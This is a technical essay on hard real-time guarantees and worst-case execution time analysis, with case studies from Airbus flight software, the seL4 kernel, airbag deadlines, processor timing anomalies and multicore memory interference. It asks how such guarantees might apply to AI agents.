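# Worst-case execution time and hard deadlines as models for guarantees about AI agents

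## What a hard real-time guarantee says

A real-time system is a computer system that has to produce the right output by a certain time. Cars, aircraft, nuclear plants and medical monitors all contain such systems. In critical systems, a late result is a wrong result, as Buttazzo (2011) puts it in the textbook *Hard Real-Time Computing Systems*. A hard real-time guarantee is a statement that a system's software will meet its deadlines in every case the designers have allowed for. Engineers make this statement before the system enters service and support it with calculation and proof as well as tests.

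### Tasks and deadlines

The basic unit is the task, a program or part of a program that runs repeatedly or in response to an event. A scheduler, usually part of the operating system, decides which task the processor works on at each moment. Florida State University's *Real Time Concepts and Terms*, a set of course notes, gives the example of a furnace controller that reads each temperature sensor every 100 milliseconds and uses the reading to recompute its control output. The moment at which the task becomes ready to run is its release, and the 100 milliseconds between one release and the next are its period. (Some authors require a constant interval. Others, according to Florida State University's *Reference Model for Real-Time Systems*, let the period stand for the shortest interval that can occur.)

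The execution time of a task is the time the processor spends on it when nothing interrupts. The response time runs from release to completion, including any time the task waits while other tasks use the processor. A furnace task with an execution time of 5 milliseconds could have a response time of 40 milliseconds if more urgent tasks keep running first. The deadline is the latest time by which the task must finish, so it limits the response time. Engineers usually state the deadline as a length of time after release, written D.

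A deadline is hard if missing it counts as a failure of the system, and soft if a late result only loses some of its value. Buttazzo's textbook puts a "firm" category between them, for results that are useless when late but do no damage, such as a frame of video. One machine often runs all three kinds of task. Buttazzo recommends guaranteeing hard tasks in advance, dropping a firm task during operation if it cannot finish in time, and keeping the average response time of soft tasks low. Only the hard tasks need a guarantee in the sense used here.

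### Why fast on average is not on time

*World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans* (Musliner, Durfee and Shin, 1995) describes real-time computing as concerned with systems that are predictably "fast enough" for their surroundings. Specialists have argued for decades against the everyday use of "real time" to mean quick. Buttazzo compares a turtle with a cat. The turtle is much slower, but it copes as well as the cat does because events in its habitat are slow too, and a cat that is quick enough to catch mice can still be run over by a car.

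A system's average speed is a poor guide to whether it will meet its deadlines. Buttazzo illustrates this with a story, borrowed from the computer scientist John Stankovic, about a man who drowned in a stream with an average depth of six inches. Suppose a control program runs 100 times a second with a deadline of 10 milliseconds. It takes 2 milliseconds on average, but one run in 100,000 takes 12, so it misses a deadline about every 17 minutes. A second program that always takes 8 milliseconds never misses a deadline, even though its average run takes four times as long.

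Faster hardware does not guarantee that deadlines are met either. *Misconceptions About Real-Time Databases* (Stankovic, Son and Hansson, 1999) describes two database operations, A and B, that need the same piece of data. A has already locked the data when B arrives with an earlier deadline. A conventional database serves requests in order of arrival, so A finishes well before its deadline and B is late. A database that takes account of deadlines interrupts A, runs B and then returns to A, and this change of order lets both finish in time on the same machine.

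Tests can miss a rare delay. A timing fault that intensive testing had failed to reveal caused a costly delay to the first Space Shuttle flight. By Buttazzo's account, a brief overload during start-up could push one of the redundant processors out of step with the others, and later analysis of the code put the probability at 1 in 67. If each start-up carried that risk independently, a team that watched 46 start-ups would have about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. One in 67 is a very high failure rate for safety-critical equipment, and rarer faults are even harder to catch.

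Engineers who design for the worst case reserve processor time for critical tasks. *What is Predictability for Real-Time Systems?* acknowledges that this reserved capacity may then sit idle most of the time. The wider the gap between a task's usual time and its longest time, the more capacity is wasted.

### The worst case, the bound and the longest time observed

*The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, a 2008 survey by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, gives the standard picture of how long a task can take. It places every possible execution time of the task along one axis. The times vary with the inputs and with the processor's starting state, such as which data is already in its fast local memory. The worst-case execution time, or WCET, is the longest time the task can take on a given processor, running uninterrupted, over all inputs and starting states.

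Hardly anyone ever learns this number exactly. If engineers knew which input and starting state produced the longest run, they could set them up and time the result, but in general they do not know, and there are far too many combinations to try. So they approach the WCET from either side. Testing covers some of the possible runs, and the longest time seen in testing is the high-water mark. It lies at or to the left of the WCET, because the tests may not have included the worst run. Analysis of the program and the processor can yield a WCET bound, a computed number meant to lie at or to the right. If the analysis is correct, the three always stand in this order:

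high-water mark ≤ WCET ≤ WCET bound

Wilhelm and colleagues complain that much of the literature uses "WCET" for the longest observed execution time, the true worst-case time and the calculated upper bound alike. The distinction matters because a guarantee can be based on the upper bound but not on the longest observed time. Yet when they published their survey, most of industry was still deriving its figures from measurement.

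An analysis is sound if its bound is never below the true worst case, provided its assumptions hold. A bound is tight if it is close to the true worst case. Soundness, unlike tightness, does not come in degrees. A one-hour bound for a brake controller may well be sound, but it is too loose to be useful. Engineers blur the distinction when they call a figure "conservative" and mean only that it is large. *Real Time Spent on Real Time*, a first-hand history of one family of analysis tools, objects that for an unsound method it is not even clear which direction is "more conservative".

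The same history describes a trial of the analysis around 2001, for which the aircraft maker Airbus supplied twelve benchmark tasks of several million instructions each. The computed bounds were roughly 15% above the longest observed times. If the high-water mark is 100, the bound is about 115. The unknown WCET must lie between them, so the analysis overestimated it by at most about 15%. Airbus had its own figure, which it got by taking measurements and adding a safety margin. The computed bound fell about halfway between that figure and the high-water mark, which puts Airbus's figure near 130. Although Airbus's figure was higher, only the computed bound came with an argument that no run could exceed it.

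No method can bound the running time of every program, because such a method could also be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible. Real-time programmers avoid this problem by setting a fixed limit on how many times each loop can repeat.

### Three claims in one guarantee

"The airbag will fire in time" sounds like one claim. It is really three, and people with different skills establish them.

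- **The execution-time claim:** this program, on this processor, takes at most C. Here C is the WCET bound.
- **The scheduling claim:** tasks with these bounds, under this scheduler, all finish within their deadlines D.
- **The physical claim:** finishing within D keeps the physical system safe.

The scheduling test uses the bounds C to determine whether a set of tasks is schedulable, which means that all of them meet their deadlines in every case the model allows. The physical claim depends on those same deadlines. The test's result holds only as long as the model does. *About Real-time*, an introduction to the subject from the German university RPTU, points out that such tests need precise assumptions about the tasks, and that the assumptions have to stay true for the whole life of the system.

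In computer science, timing verification traditionally covers the execution-time claim and the scheduling claim. The physical claim comes from outside the field, as a requirement. Musliner and colleagues noted that real-time researchers take the tasks and their timing requirements as given and don't state the reasons for them. But those reasons determine D, as the example of an airbag shows.

An airbag protects a driver who hits it after it has inflated, but it can kill one who is too close while it is still inflating. Transport Canada's *Air Bag Deactivation* puts the danger zone at the first 8 centimetres in front of the airbag cover, and says that properly belted occupants who sit 25 centimetres away will touch the bag only once it is fully or almost fully inflated. The bag therefore has to start inflating early enough to be full when the driver reaches it.

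We can roughly estimate the deadline by assuming that the bag needs 30 milliseconds to inflate and that the driver can safely move 5 inches (12.7 centimetres) forward before meeting it. If the car hits something and slows at a steady rate a, the driver at first keeps moving at the old speed, and so moves forward relative to the car by ½at² in time t. At a deceleration of ten times gravity, the driver covers the 5 inches in about 51 milliseconds. Inflation takes 30 of those, so the firing signal must go out within about 21 milliseconds of impact. At fifteen times gravity, it must go out within about 12 milliseconds.

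The software gets only part of that time, because airbag algorithms start when the sensors register a jolt large enough to be a crash. This typically happens 4 to 5 milliseconds after impact, according to *Design of an Airbag Deployment Algorithm Based on Precrash Information* (Cho, Choi and Lee, 2011). That leaves a D of about 16 milliseconds in the milder of the two crashes and about 7 in the harsher one. In that time the program has to judge how severe the crash is and what kind it is before firing the bag, because in a low-speed bump the bag may do more harm than the collision.

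Real designers use better data than a steady deceleration. *Airbag Sensor Fire Time* (Shokoohi, 1995) set out a procedure that uses the full record of a vehicle's deceleration in a crash and the space available inside it, and relates the firing time to the injury the occupant would suffer. Engineers call the result the "required time to fire". It depends only on the car, the bag and the human body, so designers can know D before anyone has written the software or chosen the processor, and they can reject software that does not meet it.

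The physical claim can also fail while the other two hold. Carmakers run crash tests for only a limited set of standard scenarios. Cho and colleagues warn that an algorithm designed on those tests may misjudge a crash that does not resemble any of them, and may then fire late, fire needlessly or not fire at all. The processor could still complete every computation on time. Finishing within D keeps the driver safe only if the answer is also correct, which timing analysis does not check.

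Facts about one physical system may not hold for another. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost on its first flight in 1996 because it reused guidance software from Ariane 4. Its horizontal velocity exceeded the largest value expected for Ariane 4, and a number overflowed. The error was in the range of a value rather than in timing, but engineers can make the same mistake when they reuse a deadline worked out for a different vehicle.

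### The question for AI agents

An agent program is a program that runs on a particular machine, receives observations and produces actions. The airbag controller is one, and so is a program that drives a car or operates a computer for someone. The last two usually contain learned components, which are parts, such as neural networks, whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing line by line from requirements.

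Musliner and colleagues were trying to join AI to hard deadlines in the early 1990s. In their example, a simulated robot arm packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. The system fails if an arriving part pushes the one before it off the end of the belt. Placing a rectangular part takes at most 2.7 seconds, and the robot must be ready to do so at least once every 11.2 seconds. This example contains all three claims, and the belt sets the deadline. The difficulty was the AI planner that worked out how to pack unfamiliar shapes. A planner searches through possible courses of action, and its longest search may take several orders of magnitude more time than its average one. Musliner and colleagues added that for systems that learn, there may be no upper limit at all. They kept the planner outside the guarantee by letting the robot stack unfamiliar parts on a table while the planner ran.

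That solution depended on having a table and a conveyor belt whose speed somebody had measured. Many of the jobs people now give to AI agents have no equivalent of the belt. Theorists who ask what an agent program should achieve on a real machine often answer with bounded optimality, which means being the best-performing program that the machine can run, but being the best does not by itself imply any D. Of the three claims, the physical one has the least obvious counterpart for an AI agent. One can ask whether a program with learned components has a usable C, and whether it can share a machine with other tasks and still finish on time. A counterpart to the physical claim would have to be a requirement that people can fix before they build the agent and that keeps the agent's surroundings safe if the agent meets it.

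## How a worst-case execution time bound is computed

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it ever stops, so no tool can bound every program's running time. For example, a program could check the whole numbers one by one and stop at the first that violates some mathematical conjecture. Because the program stops only if the conjecture is false, a tool that could bound its running time, or report that no bound exists, would settle the conjecture.

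Turing's result strictly concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a program that takes no outside input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. In principle, someone could run it to find out which. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so this could take far too long to be practical.

### Programs with a limit on every loop

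Kirner and Puschner's *Classification of WCET Analysis Techniques* describes two ways round the problem. One is to restrict the programming language so that it allows only programs a tool can analyse. The other is to keep an ordinary language and have the programmer supply the missing facts, such as the largest number of times each loop can run. Real-time programmers usually do some of both. They limit every loop, and they either avoid recursion, in which a function calls itself, or limit its depth.

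These limits can change what a program computes. For example, a routine might find a square root by improving a guess until the error is small enough. Allowing at most 20 rounds bounds the running time, but the routine must then return an answer even if the error is still too large. Someone has to show that 20 rounds are always enough, or that the rest of the system can cope with a less accurate answer. Musliner and colleagues kept a planner outside their robot's guarantee. Capping the planner's search would likewise bound its running time, but the search might then end without a plan.

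An execution-time guarantee covers only programs written under such restrictions. If a loop has no limit, no later analysis can produce a bound.

### From machine code to a map of the program

The standard way to bound a restricted program's worst-case execution time is static analysis, which examines the code without running it. One of the best-known tools is aiT, made by the German company AbsInt. Most other tools follow similar steps.

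The analysis starts from the executable, the machine code that the processor will run. Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, often merge, copy or reorder parts of a program, so the loops in the source may not match those in the executable. The executable also contains the memory addresses that later steps need. The tool divides this code into basic blocks, which are sequences of instructions that always run from beginning to end, and identifies which blocks can follow each one. The result is a control-flow graph, with the blocks as points and the possible moves between them as arrows.

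The map must contain every path a real run could take, because a missing path can make the bound wrong. It may also contain paths that no run could take, since these can only raise the bound. The hardest jumps to map are those whose destination the program computes as it runs. For example, a function pointer is a variable that holds the address of the function to call next. If aiT cannot work out where a call through the pointer may lead, the user has to list the destinations.

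The next step, value analysis, computes a range for the contents of each register (a small working store in the processor) at each point in the program. Suppose a sensor reading lies between 0 and 1,023, and the program divides it by 64, drops the remainder and uses the result to pick an entry from a table. The result must lie between 0 and 15, so the program can read only the first 16 entries. If the program later checks whether the result is above 20, the check always fails, so the tool can ignore any path on which it succeeds.

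The general technique is abstract interpretation. The tool works through the program using descriptions of sets of values, such as "between 0 and 15", instead of particular values, so it covers all inputs at once. The sets may include values that never occur, but they must not leave out any value that can.

These ranges also help to bound loops. Bound-T, a tool originally developed for spacecraft software, looks for a variable that changes by at least a minimum amount in the same direction on each pass through the loop. If a counter starts at 0, rises by 1 or 2 on each pass, and ends the loop when it reaches or passes 10, the loop can run at most ten times.

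Sometimes the ranges are too wide to be useful. *Computing the Worst Case Execution Time of an Avionics Program*, by Souyris, Le Pavec and colleagues, describes an Airbus program that looks up sines and cosines in a table, at a position computed from a floating-point number (a number with a fractional part). aiT did not analyse floating-point arithmetic, so it put no limit on the position, and the engineers had to supply the limits of the table in an annotation. Gaps in the tool's analysis are harmless because they lead to a loose bound or none, but a mistaken annotation is more dangerous. Kirner and Puschner warn that information that excludes a possible path can make the computed figure too low.

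### What is certainly in the cache

The tool then needs an upper bound on the time each block takes. On most small processors of the kind found in appliances, it only has to add up the cycles (ticks of the processor's clock) for each instruction, according to *Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Embedded Real-Time Systems* (Engblom, Ermedahl and colleagues). On faster processors, the time for an instruction may depend on what ran before it. *An abstract interpretation-based timing validation of hard real-time avionics software* (Langenbach, Heckmann and colleagues, 2004) names this as a main difficulty in analysing flight control software.

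The biggest cause is the cache, a small fast memory that holds copies of recently used data and instructions. Suppose an access takes 1 cycle if the item is in the cache (a hit) and 100 if the processor has to go to main memory (a miss). If 950 out of 1,000 accesses are hits, the 1,000 accesses take 5,950 cycles in total. An analyst who assumed that every access missed would calculate 100,000 cycles, about 17 times as many.

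Cache analysis recovers part of this difference by computing which items are in the cache at a given point no matter how the program got there. For example, a cache might have room for two items and discard the less recently used one when it needs space. A program reads x, then reads either y or z depending on a branch, then reads x again. Just before the second read of x, the cache holds either x and y or x and z. The tool keeps only what appears in both cases, so x is definitely in the cache and the second read takes 1 cycle. If the program read y at that point instead, the read might miss, and the tool would have to allow for that.

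If the first side instead reads y and then w, those two items push x out of the cache. After the sides rejoin, the second read of x is no longer guaranteed to find x in the cache, even if the program hardly ever takes the first side.

Ferdinand and Heckmann describe how aiT separates accesses that are certain to hit the cache from those it cannot classify. They found that the contents of the cache are less predictable on processors that do not strictly discard the least recently used item. Chronos, a research tool from Singapore, classifies each access as a hit, a miss or unclear. It gives an unclear access a range of times, from that of a hit to that of a miss. In general, a tool has to consider both possibilities instead of simply counting the access as a miss, because some processors have timing anomalies, in which a hit makes the whole program slower than a miss would.

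Processors also start new instructions before earlier ones have finished. Pipeline analysis works out how far the instructions can overlap, and combines this with the cache analysis to bound each block's execution time.

One bound per block is often too crude. On the first iteration of a loop, the processor may have to fetch the instructions from main memory, while on later iterations it finds them in the cache. Wilhelm and colleagues give the example of a loop with 100 iterations, where one is slow and the others take half as long. If the slow iteration takes 100 cycles, the loop takes 5,050, but a tool that assumed every iteration was slow would report 10,000. Tools therefore often analyse the first iteration separately from the rest, and analyse a function separately for each place that calls it. This tightens the bound but greatly increases the number of blocks the tool has to handle.

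### Finding the longest path without listing the paths

Once the tool has a map of the program and an execution time for each block, it can search for the path that takes longest. Listing every path soon becomes impractical. A loop with two branches has 1,024 possible paths after ten rounds and more than a billion after thirty. Li and Malik presented a way to avoid listing them in *Performance Analysis of Embedded Software Using Implicit Path Enumeration* (1995). They built it into Cinderella, a program for the Intel i960, a popular embedded processor at the time.

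Once each block of code has a fixed execution time, the total time depends only on how often each block runs, not on the order. The method therefore treats these counts as unknowns and looks for the combination with the highest total time, subject to constraints that every real path must satisfy.

Consider a program whose entry block costs 4 cycles. It then reaches a loop, where a test costing 2 cycles decides whether to go round again. Each round takes either branch A, at 8 cycles, or branch B, at 5, and returns to the test. The loop can go round at most ten times, after which an exit block costs 3 cycles. Write e, t, a, b and x for the number of times the entry, the test, the two branches and the exit run. The tool has to maximise

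4e + 2t + 8a + 5b + 3x

subject to these constraints:

- e = 1, because the program starts once.
- t = e + a + b, because the program reaches the test from the entry or from one of the branches.
- t = a + b + x, because after each test it goes to a branch or to the exit.
- a + b ≤ 10, which is the loop bound.

The two equations for t are flow constraints, which require the program to leave a block as often as it enters it. Together they force x to equal 1. The total is highest when all ten rounds take branch A. The test then runs eleven times, once for each round and once more to end the loop.

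| Block | Cost in cycles | Runs in the worst case | Runs if A is limited to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Loop test | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| Branch A | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Branch B | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Exit | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total cycles** | | **109** | **88** |

The last column shows the effect of adding one more fact about the program. Suppose branch A handles a waiting message, at most three messages can be waiting when the loop starts, and no more arrive until the loop ends. The engineer adds the constraint a ≤ 3, and the bound falls from 109 cycles to 88. If four messages can in fact be waiting, a run could take 91 cycles, and the bound of 88 is unsound. The solver cannot detect the mistake, because it takes the constraints as given.

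Problems of this kind, in which the unknowns must be whole numbers and all the formulas are linear, are called integer linear programming problems. In the worst case, the time needed to solve them may grow exponentially with the size of the program. In other fields, people often settle for a heuristic, which quickly finds a good solution without showing that it is the best. A delivery company, for example, loses little if its route is 2% longer than the shortest one.

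Heuristics are unsafe for computing timing bounds, and Wilhelm and colleagues rule them out, because any solution short of the maximum gives a bound that is too low. A heuristic might stop at six rounds of branch A and four of branch B. These counts satisfy all the original constraints and give a total of 97 cycles, but a real run could take 109. An approximation is safe only if any error makes the bound too high. For example, a tool may drop the requirement that the counts be whole numbers, because allowing more combinations can raise the maximum but never lower it.

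### Bounding memory as well as time

A program that runs out of memory can fail as badly as one that runs out of time. Each time a program calls a function, the processor sets aside stack memory for that function's local data and frees it when the function returns. If the stack outgrows its reserved space, it may overwrite other data, causing faults that are hard to trace.

Suppose the main part of a program uses 40 bytes of stack. It calls f, which uses 100 bytes. After f returns, the main part calls g, which uses 60 bytes and calls h, which uses 80. Stack use is highest inside h, at 40 + 60 + 80 = 180 bytes, compared with 140 inside f. A tool can find this maximum by using value analysis to track the register that marks the top of the stack, then combining the results with a map of which functions call which. As with time, no bound is possible if a function calls itself without limit. Interrupt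 routines can start at any moment, so if they share the stack, the engineer has to add their stack use to the total.

Stack bounds are easier to compute than time bounds because the cache doesn't affect how many bytes of stack a function uses. Measuring the deepest stack use reached in tests has the same weakness as measuring the longest execution time. *Efficient Verification of Non-Functional Safety Properties by Abstract Interpretation*, an overview from AbsInt, reports that industry increasingly uses static analysis of both time and stack use when validating and certifying safety-critical software.

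Heap memory makes execution time harder to bound. A program can request or release a block of any size at any time. Rules for safety-critical code usually forbid such requests once the system is running, for several reasons. The address of a new block is known only at run time, so an analysis tool can predict little about which later accesses will hit the cache. Wilhelm and colleagues list dynamically allocated data among the features that "easily ruin precision". The time it takes to find a free block can also vary with the program's earlier requests and releases.

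A memory request can also fail when plenty of memory is free. If a program fills a 100-byte heap with ten 10-byte blocks and then frees every second block, 50 bytes are free, but no two free blocks are next to each other, so a request for 20 bytes fails. Some allocators have a fixed maximum running time, but someone still has to show that the memory will never run out or break up in this way. Most designers of hard real-time systems avoid the problem by allocating all memory at start-up.

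### How tight the bounds are at Airbus

According to Wilhelm and colleagues, the aviation industry was using timing-analysis tools by 2008 on its most safety-critical systems, including the computers that move the control surfaces of the Airbus A380. The most detailed account is the 2005 paper by Souyris and colleagues, most of whom worked at Airbus. They applied aiT to two safety-critical programs.

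The first program consists of 24 tasks. A clock starts them one after another in a fixed order, and each must finish before the next tick. A code generator assembled nearly all of the program from a small set of standard components, such as filters and comparisons. Airbus used to measure each component from the worst starting state and add up the results, which worked on processors with few or no caches. On the newer processor, engineers could hardly tell what the worst starting state was, and the sums were so high that Souyris and colleagues call them useless. The bounds from aiT were typically about 25% above the measured times, so they exceeded the true WCET by at most that much.

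The second program reads lists of instructions from 256 tables and contains many loops and branches. Its bounds were about 50% above the measured times. Souyris and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the tests, because they found it difficult to create conditions close to the worst case, so the measured times may have been too low. Nobody can say how large that part is without knowing the true WCET. The analysis took an average of 12 hours per table, but the engineers could spread the work over many computers, and the bounds were low enough to show that the program met its timing requirements.

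Wilhelm and colleagues found no trend toward tighter bounds in the published figures, even though the tools had improved. Cache misses had come to take more cycles, so each unclassified access added far more to the bound. In a 1995 study, the overestimate was 20–30% on a processor where a miss took 4 cycles. The Airbus trial with bounds about 15% above the longest observed times used a processor where a miss took about 25 cycles. On the board that Souyris and colleagues used, fetching an instruction from main memory could take 60 cycles, and reaching data on another device about 200. On processors without a cache, student projects on industrial code mostly found bounds 5–15% above the measured times, and on the simplest chips a tool can compute the WCET exactly.

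### How tight the bounds are for an operating system

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that passes messages between programs and keeps them from interfering with one another. It comes with a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. In 2011, Blackham, Shi and colleagues, in *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel*, set out to bound the time for which the kernel can delay the response to an urgent signal.

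The kernel suited the analysis well because it had only about 8,700 lines of C code, never stored function pointers while running, and left memory allocation to the programs above it. Even so, Blackham and colleagues had to specify the maximum number of iterations for 56 loops by hand. Analysing each function separately for each place that calls it turned 2,384 basic blocks into about 400,000 and produced a maximisation problem with 2.3 million unknowns. A commercial solver took about four hours to find the maximum.

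The first bound was over 20 milliseconds, for a path that no real run could take. Blackham and colleagues added constraints to exclude such paths until they reached one that could happen, in which the kernel deletes a large collection of address spaces. This lowered the bound to about 1.6 milliseconds. They then recreated this case on the real processor and measured 0.3 milliseconds, so the bound was 5.4 times the observed time. For other ways of entering the kernel, the ratio was between 8 and 10.

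To find out why, they also compared computed and measured times for ordinary requests, forcing the analysis to follow the exact path the processor had taken. The bounds were still about six times the measured times on average. Impossible paths could not explain this, so the difference had to come from how the analysis treated the cache and pipeline, and from the difficulty of provoking their worst behaviour in a test. Because the processor chose at random which item to discard from its cache, the analysis had to assume the cache was only a quarter of its real size to be safe.

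A later analysis on a different processor gave a bound about four times the longest observed time. Trustworthy Systems' *WCET*, a project page from the group behind seL4, suggests that the true WCET is much closer to the observed time than to the bound, but says this is unproven.

The analysis helped the kernel's designers even though its bounds were loose. seL4 used to leave blocked programs in its queue of programs waiting to run, which saved time on average because most of them would soon be ready again. The analysis showed that in a bad case the queue could fill up with blocked programs, and the kernel would have to remove them all before it found one to run. Blackham and colleagues worked with the developers to replace the design.

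Setting loop limits by hand is tedious and error-prone. In *High-Assurance Timing Analysis for a High-Assurance Real-Time OS* (2017), Sewell, Kam and Heiser automatically found limits for all 69 loops that needed one. Their tools could bound only 48 from the executable alone, because compilation discards information such as whether two pointers can refer to the same memory. They found limits for the other 21 by linking the executable to the source code and to facts already proved about the source. This required a few notes in the source, which the existing proof system could verify.

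Sewell and colleagues also automated the search for impossible paths. In a configuration that forbids most complex requests, excluding these paths cut the bound by 55%, to about 1 millisecond. With nearly all requests allowed, it cut the bound by only 8%, to about 12 milliseconds, because a single long loop accounted for most of the time. For the 12-millisecond figure, they treated three slow operations as if they were already interruptible, because those operations had no satisfactory bound in the verified kernel.

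An automatic proof can reach a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. In one test on standard benchmark programs, a tool reported that a loop could run zero times, although the loop did run. The program's main function lacked a statement that the tool's rules for C require. The tool assumed that no program breaks those rules, and from this it correctly deduced that the main function could never run.

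None of these figures applies to the current kernel. In *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026) explain that seL4 "lost any hard real-time guarantees" because the old tool fell out of maintenance, the kernel changed a great deal, and the chip designer Arm stopped publishing instruction timings. Arm later resumed publishing them for its simpler processors. As a replacement, Sillitoe and colleagues chose Heptane, a French research tool, over OTAWA, which seemed to be unmaintained, and Platin, which is tied to a particular compiler. A recent graduate with no experience of timing analysis spent five to six months adapting Heptane, which can now process the entire kernel in about three hours.

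The current result of 21 million cycles is a placeholder. It assumes that each loop runs at most ten times and uses invented instruction and memory speeds. Some loops in the new kernel have no fixed limit because they go through queues and tables whose size depends on how the system is set up. For those, Sillitoe and colleagues will need either a formula instead of a single number or more points at which the kernel can be interrupted. They are also working out instruction times for a processor whose complete design is open source. They take the longest time seen in simulation as a candidate bound, then use a proof tool to check that the processor can never exceed it. They expect to finish that part in early 2027.

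## What the bound assumes about the processor

A static analysis tool works with a processor model, a simplified description of the chip's caches, pipeline, memory and connections. The tool therefore proves the bound for the model, and the bound applies to the chip only if the model is conservative, meaning that it never underestimates how long the chip can take.

A safe bound on execution time needs a detailed model of the particular chip. *FreeSBee* (2026) describes tools for compiling code whose running time must not depend on secret data. It checks the compiled code with TimingProfiler, a tool similar to aiT that uses a generic model of a simple processor. A function passes if its longest and shortest computed times are equal. This is a reasonable way to check that running time does not depend on secrets, but because the model is generic, the longest time is not a safe bound for any particular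 chip.

### Checking the model against the chip

Chip makers seldom publish enough for anyone to build such a model and confirm that it is right. Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that a tool's results need further assurance before people can trust them. Simulators have the same weakness. Wilhelm and colleagues cite a comparison in which SimpleScalar, a simulator that some timing-analysis groups used, gave times very different from those measured on an Alpha processor, although they add that the measurements were also open to question.

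Engineers can check a model by running test programs on the chip and comparing the measured times with the predicted bounds. A measured time above the bound proves that the model is wrong, but a time below it proves little, because an overestimate in one part of the model can hide an underestimate in another. Looser bounds can hide more of these errors. Suppose the model allows 40 cycles for a type of memory access that can take 60. If a test program makes ten accesses that each take 60 cycles, the model underestimates their total time by 200 cycles. If it also overestimates the time spent on cache misses by 1,000 cycles, the bound is still 800 cycles too high, and the comparison doesn't reveal the error. For a program with 100 such accesses and the same overestimate, the bound would be 1,000 cycles too low.

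Another method is to record events visible from outside the chip, such as transfers to and from memory, and check that the model could have produced the same sequence. This can catch errors that cancel out in the total time. But many events in the model, including most cache hits, cannot be seen from outside the chip. Wilhelm and colleagues liken both methods to testing, which can find errors but cannot prove that there are none.

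A proof that the model matches the chip's design would be stronger, but it requires access to the design. This is why the group behind seL4 is working out instruction times for an open-source processor.

Models also become harder to build as processors become more complex. For simple 8-bit and 16-bit chips, according to Wilhelm and colleagues, building the model is straightforward but slow. On somewhat more advanced chips with a simple pipeline and perhaps a cache, a tool can analyse each feature separately and get good results. On the most powerful chips, the features affect one another, so analysing them separately can give a wrong answer.

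### When a faster step makes the program slower

Lundqvist and Stenström (1999) showed in *Timing Anomalies in Dynamically Scheduled Microprocessors* that counting an unclassified memory access as a miss can produce a bound that is too low, even though it seems safe. They compared runs of the same instructions that differ in how long the first instruction takes. A timing anomaly occurs if a slower first instruction makes the whole sequence faster, or a faster one makes it slower. They also included cases in which the running time of the whole sequence increases by more than that of the first instruction.

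In this example, a processor has two units that work at the same time, and each starts whichever waiting instruction is ready first. Instruction A runs on unit 1 and takes 2 cycles if its data is in the cache and 4 if not. Instruction B needs A's result and takes 3 cycles on unit 2. Instruction C is ready at cycle 3 and also takes 3 cycles on unit 2. Instruction D needs C's result and takes 5 cycles on unit 1.

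| Instruction | Unit | Cycles if A misses the cache | Cycles if A hits the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0–4 | 0–2 |
| B | 2 | 6–9 | 2–5 |
| C | 2 | 3–6 | 5–8 |
| D | 1 | 6–11 | 8–13 |
| **Finish** | | **11** | **13** |

When A hits the cache, B gets to unit 2 before C. C then finishes later, and so does D, which takes the longest. The mathematician Ronald Graham showed a similar effect in the 1960s, when he proved that giving a simple scheduler shorter tasks or more processors can make the whole job take longer.

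The Motorola ColdFire 5307, a fairly simple processor that has run Airbus flight software, has an anomaly with a different cause. At a conditional branch, the processor starts fetching instructions from one side before it has evaluated the condition. If the first instruction is in the cache, the processor quickly goes on to fetch more. If the condition then requires the other side, the processor has to discard this work, and the unwanted instructions have pushed useful ones out of the cache. If the first instruction is not in the cache, fetching it takes so long that the processor evaluates the condition before it can fetch any more, so a cache miss can lead to a shorter running time than a hit.

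Suppose each cache miss adds 10 cycles, and the extra fetches after an initial hit push out three blocks of instructions that the program soon needs again. The hit saves 10 cycles, but the three later misses add 30. A tool that analyzed only the case of a miss at the first step would leave out the slower run.

The ColdFire's cache can also cause anomalies without a mispredicted branch. Its rule for choosing what to discard can leave the cache in a different state after a miss than after a hit, and the state after the miss sometimes suits the following code better.

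Reineke, Wachter and colleagues gave a formal definition that covers all these cases in *A Definition and Classification of Timing Anomalies* (2006). They divide each instruction into small operations, such as fetching and executing. A run is a local worst case if each of its operations takes as long as it possibly could, given everything that happened before it. Let L be the set of local worst-case runs through a given sequence of instructions, and let |π| be the length of a run π in cycles. The model has a timing anomaly if, for some program and some sequence, there is a run π outside L such that

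|π| > |π′| for every π′ in L.

On the real chip, the complete starting state and the inputs determine whether a memory access hits or misses the cache. The model allows both possibilities only because it leaves out some of that information, so whether a timing anomaly appears can depend on how much detail the model includes.

An analysis that follows both possibilities for every unclassified access faces up to 1,048,576 combinations after twenty such accesses in a row. Lundqvist and Stenström found this much computation impractical with the techniques they knew, and proposed changing the program so that anomalies could not occur.

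Anomalies also make measurements less reliable. An engineer might empty the cache before timing a piece of code, expecting to see its slowest run, when the code would run more slowly with a full cache.

An engineer cannot rule out timing anomalies just because a processor looks simple. Researchers at first thought that anomalies could not occur in processors whose units all handle instructions in program order, but Lundqvist corrected this claim in a 2002 thesis. *Principles of timing anomalies in superscalar processors* gives examples on such hardware, and *Timing Anomalies Reloaded* (2010) demonstrates an anomaly in the LEON2, another fairly simple processor.

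### Interference from other cores

The definition of worst-case execution time doesn't specify what the rest of the chip is doing. A multicore chip contains several processors, called cores, which run programs at the same time and usually share main memory and part of the cache. One program can therefore delay another even if they never exchange data.

Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, measured this interference on two Raspberry Pi models, an Intel desktop and an NVIDIA Jetson Orin. They timed a test program running alone on one core, then again with memory-heavy programs running on three other cores. The test program read through an array twice the size of the shared cache, so most of its reads went to main memory. On the Raspberry Pi 5, interference made the program up to 88 times slower.

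The cause is how memory chips are organised. Main memory consists of banks that can work in parallel, but each bank handles only one request at a time. If each request to a bank needs a different row, a 64-byte transfer takes about 60 nanoseconds, which limits the bank to about 1.07 gigabytes per second. The Orin has 256 banks and a peak rate of 204.8 gigabytes per second, but if every request goes to the same bank in this pattern, the whole memory is nearly 200 times slower than its peak.

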